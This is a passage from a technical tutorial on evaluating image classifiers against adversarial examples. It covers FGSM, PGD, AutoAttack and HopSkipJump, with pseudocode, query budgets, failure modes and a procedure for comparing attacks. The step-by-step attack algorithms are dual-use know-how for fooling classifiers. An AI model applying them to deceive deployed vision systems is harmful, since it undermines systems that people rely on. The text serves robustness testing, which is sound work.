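With many inputs, a curved loss can also make the direction wrong. Some gradient entries change sign along the step, so the best combination of increases and decreases differs from the one FGSM computed at the start. A shorter step may not fix this. The tester can detect the problem by comparing the actual rise in loss with ε‖g‖₁, or by checking whether an attack that recomputes the gradient along the way finds many more errors within the same budget.

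A very confident model causes a different failure. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of the usual loss as

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + the sum of pᵢ∇zᵢ over all other classes i,

where z stands for the raw scores, p for the probabilities and y for the right class. When p_y is almost 1, every other probability is almost 0, so all the terms nearly vanish. A tiny gradient is no problem for FGSM, because the attack uses only its signs. But a computer rounds numbers, and once an entry is exactly zero it has no sign and the pixel doesn't move.

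Multiplying the four-input classifier's weights and its constant b by 100 does not change any input's label, and the example input is still 0.10 from the boundary. But the input's score is now 40, and the probability of class A is so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The factor 1 − p in the gradient becomes zero, so FGSM returns the input unchanged at any budget.

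Croce and Hein found the same problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every gradient entry was zero, and even a 100-step attack had almost no effect. Dividing the raw scores by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, made the attack work. In their main evaluation, a gradient attack on the usual loss lowered the model's accuracy only from 81.30% on unaltered images to 79.67%. A combination of four attacks lowered it to 40.22%.

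This is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't help an attacker find them. A tester can detect it by counting the zero entries in the gradient and checking whether accuracy stays nearly the same at every budget. One remedy is a loss based on the difference between raw scores, such as the quantity S from the first section. S still depends on the scale of the scores, so Croce and Hein divide the difference by the gap between the highest and the third-highest score.

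### Taking many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues changed FGSM into the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step leads outside the budget, the attack moves each value back to the nearest allowed one, which is called projection. Mądry and colleagues started the same procedure from a random point within the budget and used its general name, projected gradient descent (PGD).

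```
input: x, label y, budget eps, step size alpha, number of steps N

x_adv = x                                 # BIM
x_adv = x + random values in [-eps, eps]  # PGD, instead of the line above
x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)

repeat N times:
    g     = gradient of the loss at (x_adv, y) with respect to x_adv
    x_adv = x_adv + alpha * sign(g)
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - eps, x + eps) # stay within the budget
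    x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)             # stay a valid image

return x_adv
```

The iterative attack is the same as FGSM when it starts from the original input, as BIM does, and takes one step with alpha equal to eps. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss with the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

On the curved one-input example, steps of 0.04 bring the score to 0.08 and then to −0.08, so the second step succeeds. A third step also gives −0.08, but the slope has reversed at that point, so the fourth step moves the input back. The attack therefore never reaches the far side, where FGSM landed.

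The steps must add up to at least the budget. For a budget of 8 brightness levels, Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 level in each of ten steps, and Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels on CIFAR-10.

Mądry and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same two defended networks, which they had trained on PGD examples. These results from 2017 show the accuracy that remained:

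| Attack | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | MNIST, budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | |
| PGD, 40 steps | | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | | 91.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 random starts | | 89.3% |

Testing with only FGSM would have overstated robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than ten percentage points. FGSM reduced accuracy there about three quarters as much as 20-step PGD did, but on MNIST it reduced accuracy only a third as much as the strongest version of PGD. The MNIST budget is almost ten times larger, so the difference fits the finding that the linear approximation gets worse at large budgets, although the networks and the numbers of steps also differ.

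The extra accuracy takes more computing time. FGSM needs one gradient per image, 20-step PGD needs 20, and PGD with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points needs 2,000.

Mądry and colleagues' many runs of PGD ended with such similar losses that they conjectured no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Later tests showed that PGD can also fail badly, as it did on the overconfident model. Croce and Hein blame the usual loss and the fixed step size, which the tester must choose and which strongly affects the result.

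### The standard test today

The usual white-box test is now AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if the model withstands all of them:

- **Auto-PGD on the usual loss.** This version of PGD starts with large steps. It halves them when too few recent steps have raised the loss or when progress has stopped, and then continues from the best point so far.
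- **Auto-PGD on the rescaled score difference.** It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB.** This attack also uses gradients, but it looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- **Square Attack.** This score-based black-box attack tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image. It uses no gradients, so it can still work where they are misleading.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that involve no randomness. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The defended CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues resisted the attacks well, with a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

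Ordinary PGD still overestimates robustness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one defended CIFAR-10 network had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at 8/255.

Testers should also say whether they ran all of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses only a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images, and its accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than the public ones.

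Those public figures come from RobustBench, a leaderboard of defended models. The model with its best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 scores 73.71% and classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still lists this model first.

*VanillaBench*, from July 2026, instead names MeanSparse as the most robust model, with 75.28% accuracy under the standard AutoAttack. An attack adapted to MeanSparse's unusual components reduced that accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks the model second. Croce and Hein had recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, and this case shows why a new defence also needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

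Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the leading model, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, on 300 million synthetic images. Their experiments with models and datasets of different sizes led them to predict that more computing power would raise robust accuracy only slowly, up to a limit of about 90%.

Perfect robustness may not be the right goal for changes of up to 8/255. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images with which AutoAttack had fooled their robust model. They estimate that people would classify only about 90% of AutoAttack's images correctly, because roughly one in ten no longer looks like its original class. Some of the errors counted in a robust accuracy figure are therefore reasonable answers.

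Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. According to *VanillaBench*, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% on these images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

### What FGSM is still good for

FGSM is too weak to support a claim of robustness, but it is a useful check when reported next to stronger attacks, as in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. With sensible settings and the same perturbation budget, PGD should find about as many errors as FGSM or more. If it finds clearly fewer, either the PGD code has a mistake or the model's gradients are misleading.

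FGSM is also a quick way to test the setup before a long run. It should sharply reduce an undefended network's accuracy. At a budget of 0.3, it cut the accuracy of one of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks from 99.2% to 6.4%. If an undefended model loses little accuracy, the tester should check for a wrong pixel scale, a wrong label or a vanished gradient before trying anything that takes more computation.

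The other main use is in training, where speed matters most. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Work such as *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) therefore still trains with variants of FGSM, although this can leave a model with no robustness to stronger attacks.

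## Running HopSkipJump

FGSM starts from the original picture and moves away from it by a fixed amount. HopSkipJump starts from an input that the model already gets wrong, usually one that looks nothing like the original, and moves it closer to the original in rounds while checking that the label stays wrong. The attacker therefore has a successful input from the start, but doesn't know how small the perturbation will be when the queries run out.

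### The Boundary Attack and its wasted queries

The idea of shrinking a large perturbation comes from the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. For an untargeted attack, it draws every pixel at random until the model gives the noise a label other than the original one. For a targeted attack, it starts from any picture to which the model gives the wanted label. It then takes a random walk along the decision boundary:

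1. Draw random noise, scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original, and add it so that this distance stays the same. This is a sideways step.
2. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
3. If the label is wrong after that too, keep the new input. Otherwise, go back to the old one.

The attack adjusts the length of both steps as it runs. Where the boundary is roughly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of the sideways steps should end on the adversarial side. If far fewer do, the attack shortens the sideways step. The run has converged when the length of the step towards the original is close to zero.

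The perturbations end up small, but Brendel and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 million queries per picture on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. One reason is that the attack responds to a failed step only by trying again. About half of the sideways steps fail by design, and each failure shows that the original class lies in that direction, so the opposite direction probably leads away from it. Chen and colleagues built HopSkipJump to use every answer from the classifier, by averaging many of them into an estimate of which way the boundary faces.

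Both parts of that plan are older than adversarial examples in neural networks. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, trace them to research from 1997 onwards on removing digital watermarks, where the attacker has a detector that outputs only yes or no. They find HopSkipJump very similar to the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack of 2006.

### One round of HopSkipJump

A vote is the model's answer to a query, written as +1 if the label counts as a success and −1 if it doesn't. It equals the sign of S from the first section.

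An untargeted run starts from a noisy version of the original image, and a targeted run starts from an image that already has the wanted label. Chen and colleagues swap these two starting points in the algorithm summary (section IV-D) but describe them correctly in the experiments section (V-A).

Each round then begins with a binary search for a point where the label changes on the straight line between the original and the current input. The attack repeatedly queries the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the change. It returns the misclassified end of the last interval. For L2 attacks, the search stops when the interval is shorter than d^(−3/2) times the line's length, which takes 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture and 26 for an ImageNet one.

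The attack queries the model with B probes, each of which is the boundary point plus a tiny step in a random direction. It multiplies each direction by +1 if the probe gets a wrong label and by −1 if it gets the original label, then adds up the results. The components that point across the boundary add up, while the rest mostly cancel out. The sum is an estimate of the gradient of S, the direction in which S rises fastest.

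Before adding up the probes, the attack subtracts the mean vote from every vote. If 80 of 100 probes vote +1 and 20 vote −1, the mean is 0.6, so the weights become 0.4 and −1.6. The rarer votes count for more because they give more information about where the boundary is. If all the votes are the same, every weight is zero and the estimate has no direction.

Finally, the attack steps away from the boundary in the estimated direction. In round t, the step length is the current distance from the original divided by √t. If the step leads to a point with the correct label, the attack halves the step until the label is wrong. This always works if the model's answers are consistent, because the boundary point has a wrong label and a short enough step stays near it. The next round starts with a new search from the resulting point.

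```
input: original x with d values, number of rounds T, first batch B0 = 100

vote(z):                                  # one query
    +1 if the label of clip(z, 0, 1) counts as a success, otherwise -1

shrink(z, s) = x + s * (z - x)                 # L2
shrink(z, s) = clip(z, x - s * D, x + s * D)   # L-infinity, D = distance(z, x)

search(z):                                # needs vote(z) = +1
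    low = 0, high = 1
    while high - low > theta:             # d^(-3/2) for L2, d^(-2) for L-infinity
        mid = (low + high) / 2
        if vote(shrink(z, mid)) = +1:  high = mid
        else:                          low = mid
    return shrink(z, high)

z = a starting input with vote(z) = +1
for t = 1 to T:
    b = search(z)

    radius = distance(z, x) / d
    B = B0 * sqrt(t), rounded
    draw random directions u_1 ... u_B, each of L2 length 1
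    v_i = vote(b + radius * u_i) for each i
    g = sum of (v_i - mean vote) * u_i
    g = g / L2 length of g                # L2
    g = sign(g)                           # L-infinity, instead of the line above

    step = distance(b, x) / sqrt(t)
    while vote(b + step * g) = -1:  step = step / 2
    z = clip(b + step * g, 0, 1)

return search(z)
```

The L-infinity version takes the sign of the estimated gradient, as FGSM does with the true one, so every value moves by the same amount. FGSM uses the gradient of the loss at the original input, while HopSkipJump estimates the gradient of S at a boundary point. The L-infinity version also searches differently. It caps the change to each value at some amount c, leaves smaller changes alone, and looks for the smallest c that keeps the label wrong.

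The HopSkipJump paper has two mistakes that affect code written from it. Its formula for the L-infinity limit is wrong and should be max(min(zᵢ, xᵢ + c), xᵢ − c) for each value i. Its formula for moving along the line between the original and perturbed inputs gives the original at α = 1, but its binary search assumes that α = 1 gives the perturbed input.

The precision of the search has to suit the probe radius. In d dimensions, a step in a random direction typically moves only about 1/√d of its length perpendicular to the boundary. A probe of length 1/d times the current distance therefore moves about d^(−3/2) of that distance perpendicular to the boundary, which matches the precision of the L2 search. With a much coarser search, the boundary point could lie so far from the boundary that no probe crosses it, and all the votes would be the same.

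### A run on the four-input classifier

The classifier from the first section gives the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5) a score of 0.40 and the label A. The nearest point with a score of zero is 0.171 away in L2 distance. Suppose the attack starts from (0, 1, 0, 1), which scores −1.75 and gets the label B.

The midpoint of the line between them scores −0.675, so the attack keeps the half nearer the original. The next midpoint scores −0.138, which is still B, and the one after that scores 0.131, which is A. The stopping rule above would end the search here, because for four inputs it allows an interval of one eighth of the line. This example instead uses twelve halvings and stops at a distance of 0.206.

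To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the estimated direction is exact, so it points directly opposite the weights. In round 1, the step is as long as the current distance, 0.206.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Score | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.75 | 1.105 |
| After the first search | 0.407 | 0.512 | 0.488 | 0.593 | −0.0005 | 0.206 |
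| After the step | 0.231 | 0.600 | 0.444 | 0.637 | −0.483 | 0.394 |
| After the second search | 0.378 | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.562 | −0.0001 | 0.178 |
| Nearest boundary point | 0.355 | 0.473 | 0.564 | 0.536 | 0 | 0.171 |

The step nearly doubles the distance to the original, but the round still ends closer than it began. The perturbation at the boundary has a part that points straight across the boundary, 0.171 long, and a sideways part, 0.115 long. Only the first part is necessary, and the step lengthens it without changing the sideways part. The search then shrinks both in the same proportion, until the first is back to 0.171 and the sideways part is down to 0.052. Two more rounds with a perfect direction would bring the distance to 0.173 and then 0.172.

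The L-infinity version would finish sooner here. All four values of the starting input already differ from the original in the correct direction, so a first search with the same precision limits every change to about 0.10, which is the minimum.

### How good the estimated direction is

A hundred probes give nearly the right direction when the model has four inputs, but not when it has thousands. If the boundary is flat, we can calculate how far off the estimate is.

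Let g be the unit vector in the direction of the true gradient. A random unit vector u in d dimensions has a component u·g along g, with an average size of about m = √(2/(πd)). On a flat boundary, the vote is the sign of u·g, so multiplying u by its vote makes this component positive. The average of these products over B probes therefore has a component of about m along g.

The average also has parts that point elsewhere. Its expected squared length is

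1/B + (1 − 1/B) · m²,

where the first term comes from each probe paired with itself and the second from pairs of different probes. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is m divided by the square root of this sum, which simplifies to

cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + (πd/2 − 1)/B).

A cosine of 1 means a perfect direction, and a cosine of 0 means a right angle. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) derives almost the same formula in a different way and checks it against simulations.

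| Probes | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 707 (round 50) | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

With the 100 probes of the first round, the angle between the estimated and true gradients is about 82 degrees for CIFAR-10 (a cosine of 0.14) and 89 degrees for ImageNet (a cosine of 0.02). The L-infinity version uses only the signs of the estimate. If all entries of the true gradient have the same size, about 56% of these signs are right for CIFAR-10 and about 51% for ImageNet.

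For the formula to work, the boundary only has to be flat over the tiny distance the probes reach. Some evidence suggests that real boundaries are fairly flat over longer distances too. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) builds on an earlier finding that boundaries curve little near adversarial examples, and Maho and colleagues made quick progress with an attack that treats the boundary as flat.

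### Getting closer with a poor direction

A step that is 82 degrees off goes mostly sideways. It can still help, because the small part that crosses the boundary always has the right sign, while the sideways error is random. In thousands of dimensions, a random error is almost at right angles to the perturbation's existing sideways offset, so the two lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem to give much less than their sum.

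Suppose a CIFAR-10 input is at distance 1 from a flat boundary, and the first search ends at a point 20 away from the input. The first step is 20 long, and its cosine with the direction perpendicular to the boundary is 0.14. The step increases the adversarial point's distance from the input from 1 to 3.85 measured perpendicular to the boundary, and from 20 to 28 measured parallel to it. The next search divides both distances by 3.85, which reduces the total distance to 7.4.

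| Round | Probes | Cosine | Step | Distance after the next search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.14 | 20 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 141 | 0.17 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 173 | 0.19 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 224 | 0.21 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 316 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

With a single probe in the first round, the cosine would be 0.014 and the distance would rise to 22, so the step is useful only because it averages the votes of multiple probes.

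The table also shows why the attack shortens its steps and adds probes. Near the minimum, little sideways offset remains, so the random error of a long step outweighs its benefit. If every batch had 100 probes and every step were as long as the current distance, this run would stop improving at about 3.1 times the minimum.

ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many values, so the distance shrinks more slowly in the same calculation. It is about 20 after the first round and 18 after the second, which uses a shorter step and a few more probes. An attacker needs many more queries for these pictures even if the boundary is just as flat.

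### Counting the queries

Round t uses 100√t probes, which adds up to about 2,250 probes for 10 rounds and 23,900 for 50. The searches and the checks after each step add roughly 20 queries per round on CIFAR-10. The limit of 25,000 queries that Chen and colleagues set in their main experiments is therefore enough for about 50 rounds. A limit of 1,000 is enough for about five rounds, and 5,000 for about sixteen.

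The size of the first batch seems to matter little. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made all the batches up to five times larger. Each round made more progress, but the distance reached after a given number of queries stayed about the same. Maho and colleagues tried first batches of 10 and 100 on ImageNet and report the same trade-off, with smaller batches giving worse directions but allowing more rounds.

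Larger batches do save time, because the attacker can send all the probes of a round at once. In the binary search, the attacker needs each answer before choosing the next query.

Library settings can change the attack considerably. HEART's guide for testers, *How to Simulate Black Box Attacks*, starts its untargeted example with a batch of one probe and caps every batch in its targeted example at 100, so those batches never grow. These settings suit a quick demonstration, but a tester who copies them and finds a large median distance has measured a weaker attack than the one in the paper.

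### What the theorems guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove three theorems about parts of the attack. None of them covers the whole attack as people run it.

According to the convergence theorem, the perturbation gradually lines up with the gradient at the boundary, as the shortest perturbation must. The theorem assumes two classes and the L2 distance. It also assumes that the gradient of S changes only gradually from place to place and does not come close to zero anywhere on the boundary. Most importantly, it assumes that the attacker knows the true gradient, which a HopSkipJump attacker does not.

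The theorem also assumes a step equal to the distance divided by t^q, with q strictly between 1/2 and 1, while the attack uses q = 1/2. Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only convergence to a stationary point. That point could be a local minimum, meaning the closest point in its neighbourhood, and a much closer one may exist elsewhere.

The theorem about the estimate assumes that the probes start exactly on the boundary and that S is smooth nearby. Under these conditions, the estimate's average approaches the right direction as the probe radius shrinks to zero. The bound on the error grows with the square of the product of d and the radius, so the attack makes the radius proportional to 1/d. The theorem covers only the average over infinitely many batches, and a single batch of 100 probes can still be 82 degrees off, as the formula above shows.

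According to the last theorem, subtracting the mean vote makes the estimate vary less from batch to batch if the votes are uneven enough, which happens when the boundary point lies a little off the boundary. The expected vote has to differ from zero by an amount on the order of 1/√B, where B is the batch size.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 network support the choices that the theorems leave open. Dividing the step by √t worked best among the rules they compared. Dividing by t or not dividing made the attack slightly slower, and steps of a fixed length clearly hurt it. They also multiplied the probe radius by factors from 0.01 to 100, and the original radius gave the best average cosine. Subtracting the mean helped most when the radius was poorly chosen.

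### Results against earlier attacks

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and with Opt, which searches for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. The table gives the median distances they found for undefended ResNet classifiers. A smaller distance means a better attack.

| Images and goal | Attack | L2, 1,000 queries | L2, 5,000 | L2, 20,000 | L-infinity, 1,000 | L-infinity, 5,000 | L-infinity, 20,000 |
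|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| | Opt | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.128 | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 | 0.379 | 0.289 | 0.038 |
| | Opt | 8.21 | 4.76 | 1.06 | 0.613 | 0.353 | 0.339 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.134 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
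| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| | Opt | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 | 0.287 | 0.271 | 0.248 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.326 |
| | Opt | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 | 0.872 | 0.615 | 0.486 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

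HopSkipJump has the smallest median perturbation everywhere in the table. In all eight comparisons with the Boundary Attack, its median after 5,000 queries is smaller than the Boundary Attack's after 20,000. The L-infinity results somewhat overstate its advantage, since the Boundary Attack has no L-infinity version.

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or 0.031, the median untargeted attack succeeds within 1,000 queries and the median targeted attack within 5,000. Attacks on ImageNet are harder, especially targeted ones. After 20,000 queries, the median targeted L2 perturbation is 10.95, or about seven brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly over the image. Perturbations on ImageNet were still shrinking when the runs ended at 25,000 queries.

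HopSkipJump's targeted median is larger than its untargeted median in every pair, often several times larger. These results are evidence against the suggestion in HEART's guide that a targeted attack can be easier because it has a clear objective.

The CIFAR-10 medians come from 1,000 pictures, but the ImageNet medians come from only 100, in ten classes. Maho and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on 350 ImageNet pictures with another network, ResNet-18, and got worse results. After 1,000 queries, only 23% of the pictures had an L2 perturbation of 10 or less, whereas Chen and colleagues had reached a median of 9.75. After 2,000 queries, the share rose to 40%. The network, pictures, starting inputs and software all differed, so the gap has no single obvious cause, and testers should expect results to vary between setups.

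Many attacks have since used fewer queries than HopSkipJump. *Back in Black* (Kaleel Mahmood, Rigel Mahmood and colleagues, 2021) lists several, including one that estimates its direction with the same kind of +1 and −1 votes.

### When a run goes wrong

HopSkipJump can fail without an error message, and each failure makes the model look more robust than it is.

The most basic failure is that the attack never starts. HEART's untargeted example allows the software only one random starting input per picture. For eight of the ten pictures, the software reports that it found no starting input and returns the original. A tester who missed this message would count those eight pictures as having withstood the attack. A perturbation of exactly zero on a correctly classified picture is a sign of this failure. The remedy is to allow more attempts or to start from a real picture of another class.

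Inconsistent labels harm the attack more. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced a random 5% of a handwritten-digit classifier's output labels with wrong ones, HopSkipJump's median perturbation became about 3.5 times as large. With 10% wrong labels, it became six times as large. Sending each query three times and using the majority label reduced the effect, but at 10% the perturbation was still more than twice as large as without errors.

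The binary search is the step most vulnerable to wrong answers. If 5% of answers are wrong, a search of 18 queries has a 60% chance of containing at least one wrong answer. An early error can make the search end far from the boundary. If the point it returns has the original label, the next step can fail no matter how many times the attack halves the step size. Random errors affect the gradient estimate much less, because it averages over many probes. By the formula of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 5% wrong answers degrade the estimate about as much as losing 19% of the probes.

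Before a run, a tester can send the same picture 20 times to see whether the label changes, ideally using a picture near the boundary, where labels are least stable. After the run, the tester should query each result several more times. A less precise search can also help. Against one randomised defence, Chen and colleagues stopped the search once it had narrowed the boundary's position to within 1% of the line, which takes seven queries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues designed a search that estimates the error rate as it runs.

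Rounding is easy to miss because it may happen outside the attack's code, when the tester sends each query as an ordinary image file. At an L2 distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a probe moves each value by less than a thousandth of a brightness level, and rounding removes nearly all of that change. The votes then reflect only the few values that lie close to a rounding point. Typical signs are that all the votes in a batch agree and that the distance stops falling early.

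A larger probe radius fixes this. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that they could increase the radius by several orders of magnitude, with a correspondingly coarser search, without making the final perturbations noticeably larger. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that the original radius gives the best cosine, because that finding concerns the quality of single estimates rather than the results of whole runs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues chose a radius that comes to 0.55 times the current distance on CIFAR-10. At a distance of 0.5, that moves each value by a little over one level.

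Rounding can also undo a finished result, because HopSkipJump returns a point right next to the boundary, where a tiny change may restore the original label. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, the median untargeted perturbation is 0.84, which averages only about half a brightness level per value. The tester should move the result slightly further past the boundary, round it, query the rounded picture, and report that picture's distance.

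However, coarse inputs do not always stop the attack. Chen and colleagues tested it on a random forest that received handwritten digits in pure black and white. When the cut-off between black and white was 0.1, about 96% of the perturbations were within an L2 distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. When the cut-off was 0.5, most pixels had to change by at least 0.4 to have any effect. The median distance then took 3,000 queries to fall to 3, but after 25,000 queries 99% of the perturbations were within that distance.

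The last problem is that a run can settle in a local minimum. The distance normally stays flat while the attack sends its probes, as Maho and colleagues show by plotting distance against queries. By round 50, such a plateau lasts about 700 queries, so a tester who sees no progress for that long may be looking at a single round. No progress over several rounds suggests that the run is stuck or close to its minimum. A bad step can also increase the distance, so the program should keep the closest successful input found so far.

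The starting input largely determines which minimum a run reaches. Brendel and colleagues repeated the Boundary Attack ten times on one picture and got two different perturbations, a harmless difference because they were similar in size. Targeted attacks are riskier because they start from an arbitrary picture of the target class. Chen and colleagues warn that HopSkipJump can get trapped in a bad local minimum when it starts from such a picture.

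Repeating the attack from several starting pictures shows how much the result depends on them, but each full run takes thousands of queries. The tester can save queries by comparing the starting pictures first. On CIFAR-10, binary searches from 20 candidates take about 360 queries in total, and the tester can then run the full attack from the two or three that end up closest to the original.

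## Comparing the two on equal terms

A tester who runs both attacks usually gets results in different units. Papers on FGSM report the share of images on which the attack succeeds within a fixed L-infinity budget. Papers on HopSkipJump report the median distance between the original images and the adversarial examples found after a fixed number of queries. For example, an FGSM success rate of 87% at 8/255 can't be directly compared with a HopSkipJump median L2 distance of 0.21 after 5,000 queries.

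HopSkipJump's success rate means nothing without a distance limit, because every run starts from a successful input.

In their survey of 20 black-box attacks, Mahmood and Rathbun list three conditions that a paper may include in its definition of success: a changed label, a limit on queries and a limit on distance. In their ImageNet example, the Square Attack has a reported success rate of 92.2% on the Inception v3 network, and another attack, ZO-ADMM, has one close to 100%. But the Square Attack had to stay within an L2 distance of 5, while ZO-ADMM only had to change the label.

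### A procedure

The following steps put both attacks on one scale:

1. Run the model on the test images, keep the ones it classifies correctly, and draw one random sample for both attacks.
2. Choose the goal. For a targeted comparison, give both attacks the same target label for each image.
3. Choose the distance and run the version of each attack that suits it. For L2, FGSM should step along the gradient itself instead of its sign.
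4. For each image, compute the gradient once and try many values of epsilon, from small to large. Record the smallest one that changes the label.
5. Run HopSkipJump once up to the largest query limit, and record the closest successful input found after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries.
6. Round every result to whole brightness levels, query the model again, and measure the distance of the rounded image.
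7. Draw a curve of success rate against distance for FGSM and one for each HopSkipJump query count.

In step 4, a binary search would be quicker but could miss the smallest epsilon, because a larger FGSM step sometimes fails where a smaller one succeeds. If no epsilon works, the tester should keep the image and record its distance as larger than any other, because dropping the image would make FGSM look better than it is.

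A small invented example shows why the curves are necessary. The table gives the smallest successful L-infinity change for five images, in brightness levels.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Median | Success within 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | None | 2 | 80% |
| HopSkipJump, 1,000 queries | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 5 | 60% |
| HopSkipJump, 5,000 queries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 100% |

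FGSM has the smallest median, but HopSkipJump with 5,000 queries has the highest success rate, so a comparison that reports only one of these columns could favor either attack.

Testers need a stricter choice of images when they compare several models than when they compare two attacks on one model. In *From Attack to Defense*, Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) ran HopSkipJump and three other black-box attacks on many undefended networks, using only images that every network classified correctly. This tests every network on the same images, but it favours easy ones.

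### Software that has both attacks

The Python libraries Foolbox, CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) all include FGSM and HopSkipJump. Running both attacks from one library gives them the same model wrapper, pixel scale and clipping.

The default settings don't produce a fair comparison. FGSM normally uses an L-infinity budget, whereas HopSkipJump in ART and Foolbox minimises the L2 distance by default. ART's FGSM also uses one fixed epsilon by default, though an option raises epsilon in steps until the label changes.

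ART limits HopSkipJump by rounds, so the tester has to count the queries, for example by wrapping the model in a function that adds one for each image it receives. Papers often report only the rounds. Juraev and colleagues give a limit of 20 rounds, which comes to about 6,700 queries on ImageNet with the batch sizes Chen and colleagues recommend.

Two libraries may also implement the same attack differently. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, therefore tests individual implementations. For attacks that need a fixed budget, it runs a ten-step search for the smallest successful epsilon and allows 2,000 queries in total. It doesn't cover HopSkipJump, but its search is a useful model for step 4.

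### The distance can decide the winner

A full FGSM step has an L2 length of epsilon times the square root of the number of input values, which is 1.74 on CIFAR-10 when epsilon is 8/255. HopSkipJump does much better by this measure. Its median perturbation on CIFAR-10 had a length of 0.56 after 1,000 queries, about a third of FGSM's, and 0.13 after 20,000, about a thirteenth.

FGSM rarely needs a budget of 8/255 against an undefended network. In *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* (2021), a step of 3/255 fooled an 18-layer network on 82.8% of 9,276 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. That step has an L2 length of 0.65, so the median length FGSM needed was at most 0.65, not far from HopSkipJump's 0.56.

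Measured by L-infinity distance, FGSM does better than a short HopSkipJump run. Chen and colleagues found that about 70% of HopSkipJump's examples were within 8/255 of the original image after 1,000 queries. FGSM fooled a larger share of images with a distance limit less than half that size. The two results come from different networks, so they give only a rough idea of the gap.

Some researchers convert an L-infinity budget into an L2 budget to compare attacks designed for different distances. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) uses the formula

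L2 budget = epsilon × √n × √2/√(πe),

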